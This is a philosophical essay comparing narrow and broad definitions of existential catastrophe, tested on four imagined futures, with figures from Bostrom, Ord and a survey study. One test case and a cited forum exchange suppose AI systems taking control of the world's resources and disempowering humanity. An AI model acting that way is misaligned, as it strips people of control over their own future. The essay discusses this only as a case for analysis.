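# Whether a bad outcome that keeps some human life and culture should count as existential catastrophe

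## The question and four test cases

Philosophers who study the long-run future use the term "existential catastrophe" for the worst things that could happen to humanity, but they disagree about what it covers. The narrow definition includes only premature human extinction. The broad definition includes any event that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future, whether or not anyone survives. A comet that kills everybody counts under both. The definitions differ on futures in which people survive, perhaps for a very long time, but civilisation has permanently collapsed, technology has stopped advancing, or rulers whom nobody can remove have taken power.

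Two people can agree on every fact about such a future and still disagree about whether to call it an existential catastrophe. Suppose both expect a nuclear war to kill most of the world's population, the survivors to go back to subsistence farming, and their descendants to farm until the ageing sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. One says that humanity survives, while the other says that it loses nearly everything it might have had and that the farmers' lives make up for little of that loss. Further facts would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how much of its possible future humanity can lose before the loss belongs in the same class as extinction.

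### Risk, catastrophe and extinction

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts from this distinction between the chance and the event and calls it relatively clear, but writers often confuse the two. A post by the research group Convergence Analysis quotes a biosecurity paper that gives each pandemic of a certain kind a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means that only one in ten thousand such pandemics would carry any danger of ending humanity, which is implausible, since any global pandemic carries at least a tiny danger of that. The researchers presumably meant that one in ten thousand would actually end humanity.

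The chance is relative to what people know at the time. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives the first detonation of an atomic bomb as an example. Some people worried then that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the detonation as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not be sure. An event can therefore be an existential risk even if it could never have caused an existential catastrophe.

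"Global catastrophe" is a broader and less precise term. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, whom Convergence Analysis quotes, apply "global catastrophic risk" to anything that might seriously damage human well-being across the world. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the population would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. In 2002, Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable global risks, because humanity could eventually recover, even if many individuals and persecuted peoples could not.

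Congress drew the boundary differently in the United States Code, which limits "existential risk" to the potential for human extinction and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Under these definitions, a permanent collapse that leaves survivors falls in the same category as one that lasts fifty years.

Researchers also mix the terms. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what could cause extinction and how likely it is, gives the broad definition of existential risk but then confines the term to scenarios that bear on extinction, which makes the two terms interchangeable. This does little harm in a review about extinction, but it does more when the term is attached to a probability. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by the minister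 Andrew Leigh, defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, with no survivors and no recovery. It puts the odds of "such a catastrophe" this century at one in six, a figure from the philosopher Toby Ord. But Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe in the broad sense, which includes permanent collapse and irreversible dictatorship, so part of that one in six covers futures with survivors. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had suggested saying "extinction risk" whenever that will do, since everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon.

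### Where the term came from

People feared human extinction long before they had today's vocabulary for discussing it. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces this fear from early nineteenth-century fiction about "the last man" to the scientists who warned of radioactive fallout after 1945 and of nuclear winter in the 1980s. Most of these writers considered one threat at a time and feared extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

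The moral philosopher Derek Parfit gave a different emphasis in a 1984 comparison, which Bostrom (2013) quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a very much greater difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The comparison works best if the surviving 1% rebuild. If they never do, it is much less obvious whether their world should be grouped with peace or with extinction.

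Bostrom's 2002 paper took up that possibility from the start. Beard and Torres date the field to this paper, partly because it moved attention from deaths to the loss of humanity's potential, meaning what its future could still amount to. The paper defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers outcomes with survivors. Bostrom drew an analogy with smaller disasters. Death is terminal for a single person, but so are permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison, and for a people, permanent enslavement belongs in the same category as genocide. The paper's examples include a primitive society that never regains present technology and a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to prevent both revolt and progress. The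 broad use of the term is therefore the original one, at least within this literature, and not a later extension of a word that once meant extinction.

In 2013 Bostrom revised the wording. An existential risk was now one that threatened either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction ...", and extinction became one of four classes of existential risk. Greaves thinks this is probably the most cited definition, although Beard and Torres call the 2002 version perhaps the most canonical. The word "premature" excludes an ending that comes after humanity has had a long and full history, since humanity must end eventually, if only because the universe runs down. Bostrom accepts that the concept is partly evaluative, because applying the word "desirable" requires a value judgement.

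The phrase about intelligent life from Earth is meant to include descendants who are not *Homo sapiens*, as "humanity" does in most of this literature. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what people have reason to value, and a population that changed itself beyond recognition might have done something very good. This usage is harmless for most purposes but awkward when the subject is AI, because an AI system built on Earth may also be intelligent life that originated there.

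### The four cases

Definitions are easier to compare on fixed examples than in the abstract. The same four futures will serve as the test of every definition from here on:

- The farming society: after a collapse, one billion people farm without machines for a billion years and industry never returns.
- The plateau: ten billion people live well for a billion years at about today's technology and never go further.
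- The dictatorship: a world regime makes most lives grim and has a 1% chance of ever being overthrown.
- The preserved humans: AI systems control the world and its resources for good, while a human population lives on in comfort with its own culture.

The farming society and the dictatorship are similar to two of the outcomes that Greaves says a definition limited to extinction would miss, a fall to subsistence without recovery and a permanent totalitarian regime. The 1% figure also comes from Greaves. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had described a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping, and Greaves put a number on a similar case to ask how much difference a small chance of escape should make.

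The farming society's one billion people over one billion years come to 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom reaches the same number in the most conservative estimate of the lives lost to extinction, which ignores space settlement and minds that run on computers. Bostrom adds that those lives could be considerably better than the average life today. Counted in lives alone, though, the farming society gets everything that extinction would destroy on this estimate, and the plateau gets ten times as much. But Bostrom also gives a lower bound of 10^34 years of life for biological humans spread through the accessible universe, which is ten thousand trillion times what the farming society achieves. The farming society therefore looks poor but hardly cut short compared with a long human future on Earth, and negligibly small compared with a future in space.

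The plateau is the uncomfortable case for the broad use of the term, because the people living in it may have nothing to complain about. They are numerous and as well off as people in a good country today. If the plateau is an existential catastrophe, it is one only because further progress never happens.

The case of the preserved humans is now under active discussion. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes how longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, have shifted their focus from extinction towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that humanity survives in most scenarios where AI disempowers it. He later put the chance that humans last beyond 2100, given disempowerment, at more than 50% and perhaps at 80% or more. He therefore sees AI safety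 as a question about who guides the future. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, objected that there are strong arguments that extinction is the most likely result. These are forum comments with rough personal probabilities, and they don't establish what AI systems would do. But if MacAskill is roughly right, much of what people fear from AI will count as existential catastrophe only if the definition allows for survivors.

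### Meaning, badness and effort

Arguments about these cases mix up three questions: what the term "existential catastrophe" means, how bad each outcome is, and how much effort should go into preventing it. People who answer one of these questions often assume they have answered the others.

Whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe is a separate question from how bad it is. For Bostrom, an existential catastrophe need not be terrible by definition. His 2013 paper counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, while allowing that some extinctions would be relatively benign on some theories of value. An existential catastrophe could even be beneficial, if it forestalled a worse one that was otherwise certain. Similarly, someone who reserves the term for extinction can consistently hold that the dictatorship would be worse than extinction.

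Greaves points out that people with different values will disagree whichever way existential catastrophe is defined. If the definition describes events without judging them, they can agree on which events are existential catastrophes and then disagree about how bad those are. If badness is part of the definition, they will agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. So two philosophers who seem to disagree about the meaning of the term may in fact disagree about value. Greaves finds neither kind of definition clearly better for discussion.

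The case for working to prevent an outcome depends not only on how bad it is but also on how likely it is and whether anyone can change that likelihood. In 2002 Bostrom used the term "crunches" for outcomes in which human life continues but its development is permanently blocked. He counted crunches as full existential risks but thought them much less probable than sudden extinction, and he advised readers to keep them in mind without letting them play a dominant role.

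Greaves imagines someone helping a stranger across the road. The small delay changes which people are later born, and a century later the result is a permanent totalitarian regime. On some definitions, the help was itself an existential catastrophe. But spending enormous resources to prevent it would not have been rational, since nobody could have foreseen the result and refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster.

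An outcome can deserve a great deal of work even if it is not an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues this against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It argues that many interventions can improve the far future in other ways.

The usual way to combine badness and probability is to calculate expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a free and flourishing future is worth 100 units and a future spent wholly under the dictatorship is worth 0. Once the regime has taken power, there is a 1% chance of the first and a 99% chance of the second, so the expected value of the future is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. Neither future is itself worth 1, but the average shows how little a small chance of escape adds when the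 alternative is worth 0.

We can value prevention in the same units. If a takeover has a 10% chance of happening, and the future will be free without one, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 90.1. A policy that cuts the chance to 9% raises the expected value to 91.09, a gain of 0.99, which a funder can compare with what the money would do elsewhere. The calculation uses a probability and the size of a loss, so two people who agree on what the two futures are worth will get the same result even if they disagree about whether the dictatorship is an existential catastrophe.

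## Drawing the line at extinction

The simplest way to define existential catastrophe is to equate it with extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord first define it as an event that "causes the end of existence of our descendants". They later propose a broader definition, but they like this one because it marks a natural division and is easy to understand. At any moment humanity either has living members or has none. Applying this definition doesn't require deciding how much of its future humanity must lose before a disaster counts, or what would have made that future good.

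The definition also fits the word, since "existential" suggests that something's existence is at stake. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge described an existential risk on its website as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, contrasts the objective criteria in this wording with Bostrom's definition, which it calls "thoroughly normative". Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that many cases under the broad definition are "not obviously about the existence of anything". But if the complaint is right, it shows only that the broad concept needs a different name. Greaves also suggests that the broad definition may concern the existence of a flourishing future.

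A stronger argument for the narrow definition is that scientists can study extinction without first agreeing on what is valuable. *Extinction of the human species*, the review that uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, limits itself as far as possible to the question "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" It cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year, or less than one in 8,700 per century. The estimate does not account for ways in which modern civilisation may be more fragile than earlier societies. Nobody can make a similar estimate for the loss of humanity's potential, because there is no track record to base it on.

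People who reject the values of existential risk researchers can still accept estimates of extinction risk. This matters if, as Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk*, the field's usual definition depends on ethical assumptions that most people do not share. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, and Greaves notes that some scientific settings discourage evaluative language. Greaves knows of no purely descriptive definitions except those in terms of extinction.

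But other outcomes can also be described without value judgements. The farming society, for example, can be described by its population, how long it lasts and how it grows food. Greaves thinks researchers could keep "existential catastrophe" as an evaluative term, use it to choose which events to study, such as the lock-in of a regime through AI, and then study those events in more neutral language. If so, the needs of science give no reason to draw the line at extinction rather than around a list of outcomes that includes permanent collapse.

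Extinction has an advantage over the other items on such a list because it is almost certainly permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause civilisational disaster, points out that a low estimated chance of recovery does not establish that a collapse is irreversible. An observer could count the survivors but could not see that their descendants would never rebuild. The paper also says that "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" are not synonyms, and it classes human extinction as existential in its own scenarios only on the assumption that extinction would also end humanity's prospects.

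*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, instead defends the narrow definition by appealing to how people use the term. It acknowledges that philosophers of existential risk include permanent collapse and inescapable dystopias, but it proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction, because most of the current debate is about extinction. This is a reasonable way to keep one debate orderly, but it is a weak argument about where the line belongs, because the topic of a debate can change. Longtermists, for example, have recently shifted away from extinction.

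### Repairing the definition

The word "extinction" leaves open what has to go extinct. Greaves starts with the simplest definition, that an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it.

The first fault is about timing. Since humanity must end eventually, Greaves, like Bostrom, adds the word "premature".

The second fault is in the phrase "the human species". Like Bostrom, Greaves would not count it as a catastrophe in itself if humans evolved into another species. Greaves says the same of replacement by another kind of being, including AI, provided that the new beings have the two properties that make humans special. First, humans are highly sentient, meaning they have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals. Second, they are intelligent enough to have developed technology that raises populations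 and living standards, and they alone have a realistic prospect of settling other parts of the universe. This suggests replacing "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth".

The words "on Earth" also cause problems. If Earth became uninhabitable while people flourished on other planets, that would not be an existential catastrophe. And if everyone on Earth and all their descendants died, the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would not reduce the loss. Greaves handles both cases by specifying where the life came from instead of where it lives, so the definition becomes "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

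The repairs make the definition more accurate but vaguer. IEET's essay raises the case of a volcanic winter that kills every human over several decades but spares the chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are sentient and, by many standards, intelligent, so on a literal reading the right kind of life has survived. Greaves's reasons suggest that it has not, since chimpanzees have no prospect of building an advanced civilisation. But "intelligent" must then mean something like "able to develop advanced technology", and the definition does not specify how much of that ability is required.

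"Premature" is harder to apply, because an ending is early only by comparison with a later one. The farming society lasts for a billion years, about as long as Earth is likely to stay habitable. That is a full history for a species that never leaves its planet, but a very short one compared with the future of a humanity that settles other star systems and outlives the sun. A forum post, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, makes the comparison with this longer future. It argues that a permanent collapse confines humanity to Earth, so humanity dies out much sooner than it could have, and that most of the lost value comes from this early end. On this view, permanent states like the farming society can be classed as premature extinction.

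If the post is right, the farming society and the plateau both end in existential catastrophe, even on the narrow definition. But saying so requires choosing a benchmark future against which to measure the loss, and the narrow definition was attractive partly because it seemed to make that choice unnecessary. Counting only extinctions within a fixed period, such as the next thousand years, would avoid the problem and make the definition precise again, but the cut-off would be arbitrary.

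### When humanity has ended

Greaves changes what has to die out for extinction to occur. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, asks instead whether humanity could end while people are still alive. On the ordinary definition, humanity is all living human beings taken together, so it ends when the last one dies. Finneron-Burns tests this definition against three imagined cases.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, should consider this slightly better than extinction if the survivors' lives are good. Finneron-Burns doubts that people who worry about existential risk would take much comfort from that. In the Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but without complex language, art or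 science. In Hell on Earth, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate disaster or a totalitarian world government.

Finneron-Burns thinks that humanity has ended in all three cases, and concludes that "humanity" refers to more than a set of living bodies. She discusses a similar case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation knows nothing of the ones before it and has to start from scratch. Frick says that the species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not.

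If humanity consists of abilities and achievements such as reason, culture and science, it could continue without any humans, in minds copied onto computers or in conscious AI systems. Bostrom and Ord are willing to count such successors as part of humanity, but Finneron-Burns is not. She appeals to the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. From the cosmic point of view, it may be irrelevant which beings do science or make music, but it may still matter to humans that humans do these things. Finneron-Burns therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends if any of these is lost, so a future with brilliant machines but no people is no better than extinction.

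This definition gives unusual answers on the test cases. The dictatorship is close to Hell on Earth, so humanity ends when the regime makes life wretched, even though people go on living and having children. The preserved humans keep their bodies, reason, culture and comfort, so humanity survives among them, whoever controls the rest of the world. Humanity also survives on the plateau. The farming society is harder to classify. The farmers can reason and presumably have a culture, but Finneron-Burns reaches the verdict on Last Man Standing partly because the survivors are unlikely to be able to continue scientific or cultural progress. If humanity requires scientific progress, it may end in the farming society too.

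This approach gives up much of what made a line at extinction appealing. Whether people are flourishing is a value judgement, so two observers of the same regime could disagree about whether humanity still existed. Most people would also take the extinction of humanity to mean that nobody was left alive. Finneron-Burns has in effect built into the word "humanity" the judgement that Bostrom makes with the phrase "desirable future development".

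### Parfit's comparison depends on recovery

Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He sets the last war apart because it would end a human history that had barely begun. This seems to be the best reason for treating extinction as a separate category, but it assumes that history would resume after the 99% war.

A calculation shows how much depends on the assumption. Let V be the value of the future that follows peace, and let extinction be worth 0. Ignoring the immediate deaths, suppose the survivors of the 99% war have a probability p of rebuilding and reaching the same future. Suppose also, for now, that a world that never rebuilds is worth almost nothing. The expected value after the 99% war is then about p × V. The difference between this war and extinction is therefore about p × V, and the difference between peace and this war is about (1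 − p) × V.

If p is 95%, the step from the 99% war to extinction is nineteen times as large as the step from peace to that war, and Parfit is clearly right. If p is 50%, the two steps are equal. If p is 10%, the first step, from peace to the 99% war, is nine times as large as the second. If p is 0, Parfit's reason for dreading extinction applies equally to a war with survivors. The comparison provides no evidence about the real value of p, which depends on the factual question of whether a devastated civilisation can recover.

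One can dispute the assumption that a world without recovery is worth almost nothing. Someone who cares about the total amount of happiness may think that the farming society's 10^18 years of life are worth a great deal, at least compared with a long future confined to Earth. That person would still consider extinction much worse than a permanent collapse, so for them the narrow definition separates outcomes that differ greatly in value.

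In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Parfit also appeals to the view of people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care instead about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just worldwide community. They think extinction would be extremely bad because the highest achievements of these kinds are still to come. A billion farmers might write great poetry and build fair institutions, but they would never build a space telescope or sequence a genome. So for people who care mainly about science, the farming society loses most of what extinction would lose, however long it lasts. Finneron-Burns similarly concludes that this group should not consider the Stupid Virus preferable to extinction.

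### How the public judges extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction that most people would disagree with him. They questioned members of the British and American public and students at Oxford. They report 2,507 lay participants in total, slightly more than the sum of the participants in their separate studies.

In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. The main studies tested whether people find it *uniquely* bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible, and replaced his "peace" and "nuclear war" with more neutral wording. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then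 said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

Each participant saw one version of the question. The control version gave only the three outcomes. A second version replaced people with zebras, and a third replaced death with sterility. Both changes were meant to draw attention away from human victims. A "salience" version added a reminder to think about long-term consequences and a statement that humanity could recover from a catastrophe with survivors. In the "utopia" version, humanity returned to its original size after the 80% catastrophe and then had the same very long future, without war, crime or sadness, as it had if no catastrophe occurred.

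The students saw only the control and utopia versions, as did a separate group of 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The percentages below leave out participants who did not rank the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
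| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction held for the public, since about four in five people in the two control groups saw the greater difference between no catastrophe and the deaths of 80%. But small changes to the question shifted opinion considerably. A short reminder about the future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and telling people to expect a wonderful future produced clear majorities for that view. Every change had a statistically significant effect except the sterility scenario among American participants. In a blog post about the results, Schubert (2019) concluded that people's views on the subject may be relatively unstable, partly because most of them have not thought about it much.

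The exclusions matter more in some groups than in others. About a third of the Oxford students in the control group did not give the expected ranking, so the 37% figure describes only the remaining 65 people. The 86% figure for people focused on existential risk comes from 28 respondents, whom the researchers recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups. It may reflect who joins that movement as much as what people conclude when they think carefully.

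The study's most important limitation for the dispute over definitions is that none of the versions described survivors who never recover. The salience and utopia versions said that recovery was possible or certain, and the control version said nothing about it. The study therefore compared extinction with a disaster that even the broad definition would exclude, provided that humanity recovers. To find out whether people class the farming society with extinction, researchers would have to describe a catastrophe after which a billion people farm for ever. The utopia results do suggest that many people regard extinction as special because of the future it destroys, and that reason would apply equally to survivors who lose the same future.

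*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five later studies of how much priority people give to preventing extinction. The 2,147 participants, from the United States and China, thought that society should devote far more resources to it. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the very highest priority. Arguments did little to change their judgements about the relative importance of prevention.

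### The regime and the supervolcano

The main objection to the narrow definition comes from a case that Cotton-Barratt and Ord call Example A. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and nobody can escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano erupts, its ash makes farming impossible for decades, and everyone dies. If an existential catastrophe is an extinction event, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage was done when the regime entrenched itself, after which something was bound to cause extinction eventually. They want a definition that counts the takeover as the existential catastrophe.

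A defender of the narrow definition could reply that the takeover does count, because it helped to cause the extinction. A free civilisation might have spread to other planets or stored enough food to survive the ash. This reply works for some versions of the story, but it fails if the eruption would have killed everyone on the same day under any government. In that case, all the regime's harm occurs in the thousands of years before the extinction. That harm could be enormous, but the takeover still does not count as an existential catastrophe under the narrow definition.

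In an example from Greaves that involves no tyrant, extreme climate change permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support but does not bring extinction any closer. Over a long enough period, far fewer people would live than otherwise, perhaps fewer than if a larger population had died out early. Someone who dreads extinction because of the lives it prevents has the same reason to dread this outcome.

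The narrow definition can also include events that some people do not consider terrible. Greaves mentions the view that early human extinction would be good overall because of the harm humans do to other animals. Someone who holds this view could still want a term for the worst things that might happen, and would probably apply it to a permanent totalitarian takeover. But the narrow definition leaves out such a takeover and includes extinction, which this person thinks would be good.

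These objections show that other outcomes besides extinction belong among the worst ones, but they don't make the concept of extinction any less useful. Researchers can still study extinction risk under that name, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend, whatever "existential catastrophe" means. If "existential catastrophe" only means extinction, however, no single term covers both extinction and the takeover in Example A. This is a good reason to prefer the broad definition in technical work. It is a weaker reason in public discussion, where many listeners will assume that "existential" refers to extinction.

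That difference suggests a compromise: using different definitions for different audiences. Researchers could tell the public that existential risks are risks of extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and define them among themselves as risks of a significant loss of expected value. Even the public definition would cover more than extinction, and unless it required the collapse to be permanent, it would include cases that Bostrom's excludes. One practical danger is that a figure's meaning can change as it passes from one audience to the other, as happened with Ord's one in six in the Australian Treasury's lecture.

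## Loss of humanity's potential

In the case of the regime and the supervolcano, definitions based on potential place the catastrophe at the takeover, when humanity loses the good futures that were open to it. According to Greaves, most of the current literature on existential risk takes this approach. The approach needs some account of how much potential humanity had and how much of it humanity must lose for the loss to count as an existential catastrophe.

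### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom sorts the risks that his 2013 definition covers into four classes, according to whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does. A mature civilisation has economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. It could presumably send self-replicating probes to other stars, redesign human biology and run minds on computers. It counts as mature even if it does none of these things, as long as it could quickly develop the means.

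- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation may collapse without recovering, level off on a plateau, or collapse and recover again and again.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

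Under this scheme, extinction is not premature if humanity has already reached the limit of its capabilities. Bostrom calls it an "existential success" if humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential before the universe runs down. A footnote defines "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, so a volcanic winter that killed all humans would still count as extinction if chimpanzees survived.

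In a flawed realization, humanity has the technology but gets only a small part of the value it could have had, and it cannot feasibly put this right. Bostrom's example is a future in which machines replace people and build a rich, capable civilisation but are not conscious, so arguably nobody is there to enjoy it. Another possibility is a good start that inevitably decays, perhaps because rival factions burn up cosmic resources in a race to colonise space. Bostrom includes subsequent ruination, which happens after maturity, mainly for completeness, since people today can do nothing about it except help humanity reach maturity in good condition.

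Bostrom defines extinction and permanent stagnation by descriptive criteria. Identifying either requires knowing whether humanity survived and what technology it reached, but not how well anyone lived. The plateau is therefore an existential catastrophe under these definitions, however happy its ten billion inhabitants are. This fits Bostrom's view that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition. Identifying flawed realization or subsequent ruination does require value judgements.

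Bostrom groups stagnation with extinction because permanently losing the chance to reach technological maturity is, at first sight, an enormous loss. Mature technology would get more value out of each unit of matter and energy, and space settlement would make far more matter and energy available. A stagnant civilisation might also be unable to survive once the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

This argument depends on what people would do with the technology. Bostrom's definition concerns humanity's potential for *desirable* development, but the criterion for one of his classes, permanent stagnation, does not mention desirability. Someone who expects technology beyond today's to add little of value could agree that the plateau is permanent stagnation and still deny that it destroys any potential for desirable development. Bostrom can treat permanent stagnation as a loss of that potential because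 he thinks a mature civilisation could plausibly create astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

The same difficulty arises in Bostrom's chart of risks by scope and severity. An existential risk must be at least "crushing", meaning it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. The plateau is crushing only compared with the lives its inhabitants could otherwise have had.

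### Ord's definition

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential risks more briefly, as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's definition. Ord does not mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. The definition does not mention permanence either, but Ord intends it. In a later paper, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2023), he writes of "irrevocably destroying" this potential.

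Bostrom classifies futures by technology, whereas Ord distinguishes three kinds of bad future that humanity could lock itself into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), and a world whose civilisation is intact but has "little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord's example of collapse was people who must live as foragers for ever because a catastrophe has ruined the environment, and his example of dystopia was a totalitarian regime that enslaves the world.

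Ord also divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. As an EA Forum topic page summarises it, nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a familiar example of an enforced dystopia.

Desired dystopias are less familiar. Ord's examples, which Convergence Analysis quotes, include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and a world that never recognises some serious form of harm. In another, people deliberately replace themselves with machines, without realising that the machines cannot feel. Each of these is an existential catastrophe even though its inhabitants approve of it. Bostrom makes a similar point by imagining a genie who reliably grants humanity one wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, humanity could still choose a dismally flawed future.

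Neither Bostrom nor Ord discusses the four test cases in exactly this form, but their criteria sort them roughly as follows.

| Test case | Bostrom's class | Ord's type |
|---|---|---|
| Farming society | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | Unrecoverable collapse, if the farmers have no civilisation |
| Plateau | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Unrecoverable dystopia, if any |
| Dictatorship | Permanent stagnation if the regime blocks technology, otherwise flawed realization | Unrecoverable dystopia |
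| Preserved humans | Flawed realization, if the AI systems achieve little of value | Unrecoverable dystopia, on the same condition |

Ord's types fit the farming society and the plateau less easily than Bostrom's do. A billion farmers could have cities, writing and laws, as ancient Egypt did, so it is unclear whether they would be living in a world without civilisation. "Dystopia" is an odd word for the plateau, where people live well, and it fits only in the sense that the plateau has little value compared with what was possible. Ord does say, though, that locking in the present state of the world would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds it.

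The two approaches may also disagree about whether it matters why the plateau lasts. For a future to be stagnant, Bostrom requires only that humanity never reaches maturity, while Ord requires the destruction of its potential. People who could resume progress in any century but never do seem to keep their potential and waste it. Michael Aird, who wrote the Convergence Analysis post, distinguishes such waste from an existential catastrophe. Bostrom may agree, since he also describes stagnation as the loss of the *opportunity* to reach maturity. The test case specifies only that progress never resumes, so on a strict reading of "potential" we would also need to know whether it could have resumed.

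Humanity can lose its potential long before anyone notices. On climate change, Ord worries that people alive now might make a later disaster all but certain, in which case the existential catastrophe would happen now. Aird adds that such a loss could be slow and need not look like a catastrophe.

### The choice of benchmark

Whether an outcome destroys most of humanity's potential depends on the benchmark. We can see how much the benchmark matters by comparing Bostrom's figures with the farming society's 10^16 lives and the plateau's 10^17.

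Bostrom gives two lower bounds on how much life there could be if humanity settles space. The bound for biological humans is 10^34 years of life, or 10^32 lives. It assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years. Together, these figures imply that about 10^19 stars are within reach.

The other lower bound is for minds that run on computers. Bostrom assumes that a star can power 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain performs 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 minds at once. Stars last about five billion years on average, so 10^19 stars give 10^19 × 10^25 × 5 × 10^9 = 5 × 10^53 years of life. Bostrom rounds this to 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives.

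If every life is worth the same, these are the shares of each benchmark that the two societies keep:

| Benchmark | Farming society | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| The plateau (10^17 lives) | 10% | 100% |
| Biological humans in space (10^32 lives) | 1 part in 10^16 | 1 part in 10^15 |
| Software minds in space (10^52 lives) | 1 part in 10^36 | 1 part in 10^35 |

How much of humanity's potential the plateau loses depends on the benchmark, even though life there is the same either way. If the plateau itself is the benchmark, it is a complete success, and the farming society loses 90% of what humanity could have had. Both lose practically everything when compared with the settlement of space.

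The assumption of equal welfare matters only for the modest benchmark. If a farmer's life is worth half as much as a life on the plateau, the farming society keeps 5% of the plateau's value instead of 10%, but its share of the value of either future in space remains negligible. The plateau would keep 10% of the software future's value only if each life on it were worth 10^34 lives of software minds.

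Doubts about whether space settlement is feasible do little to weaken the conclusion either. Bostrom considers giving the software estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, which still leaves 10^50 lives if the benchmark is an average over possible futures. People who doubt that software could be conscious can use the figure for biological humans, but the plateau's share of that future is also tiny. A better objection is to the simplified theory of value behind the calculation, on which two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.

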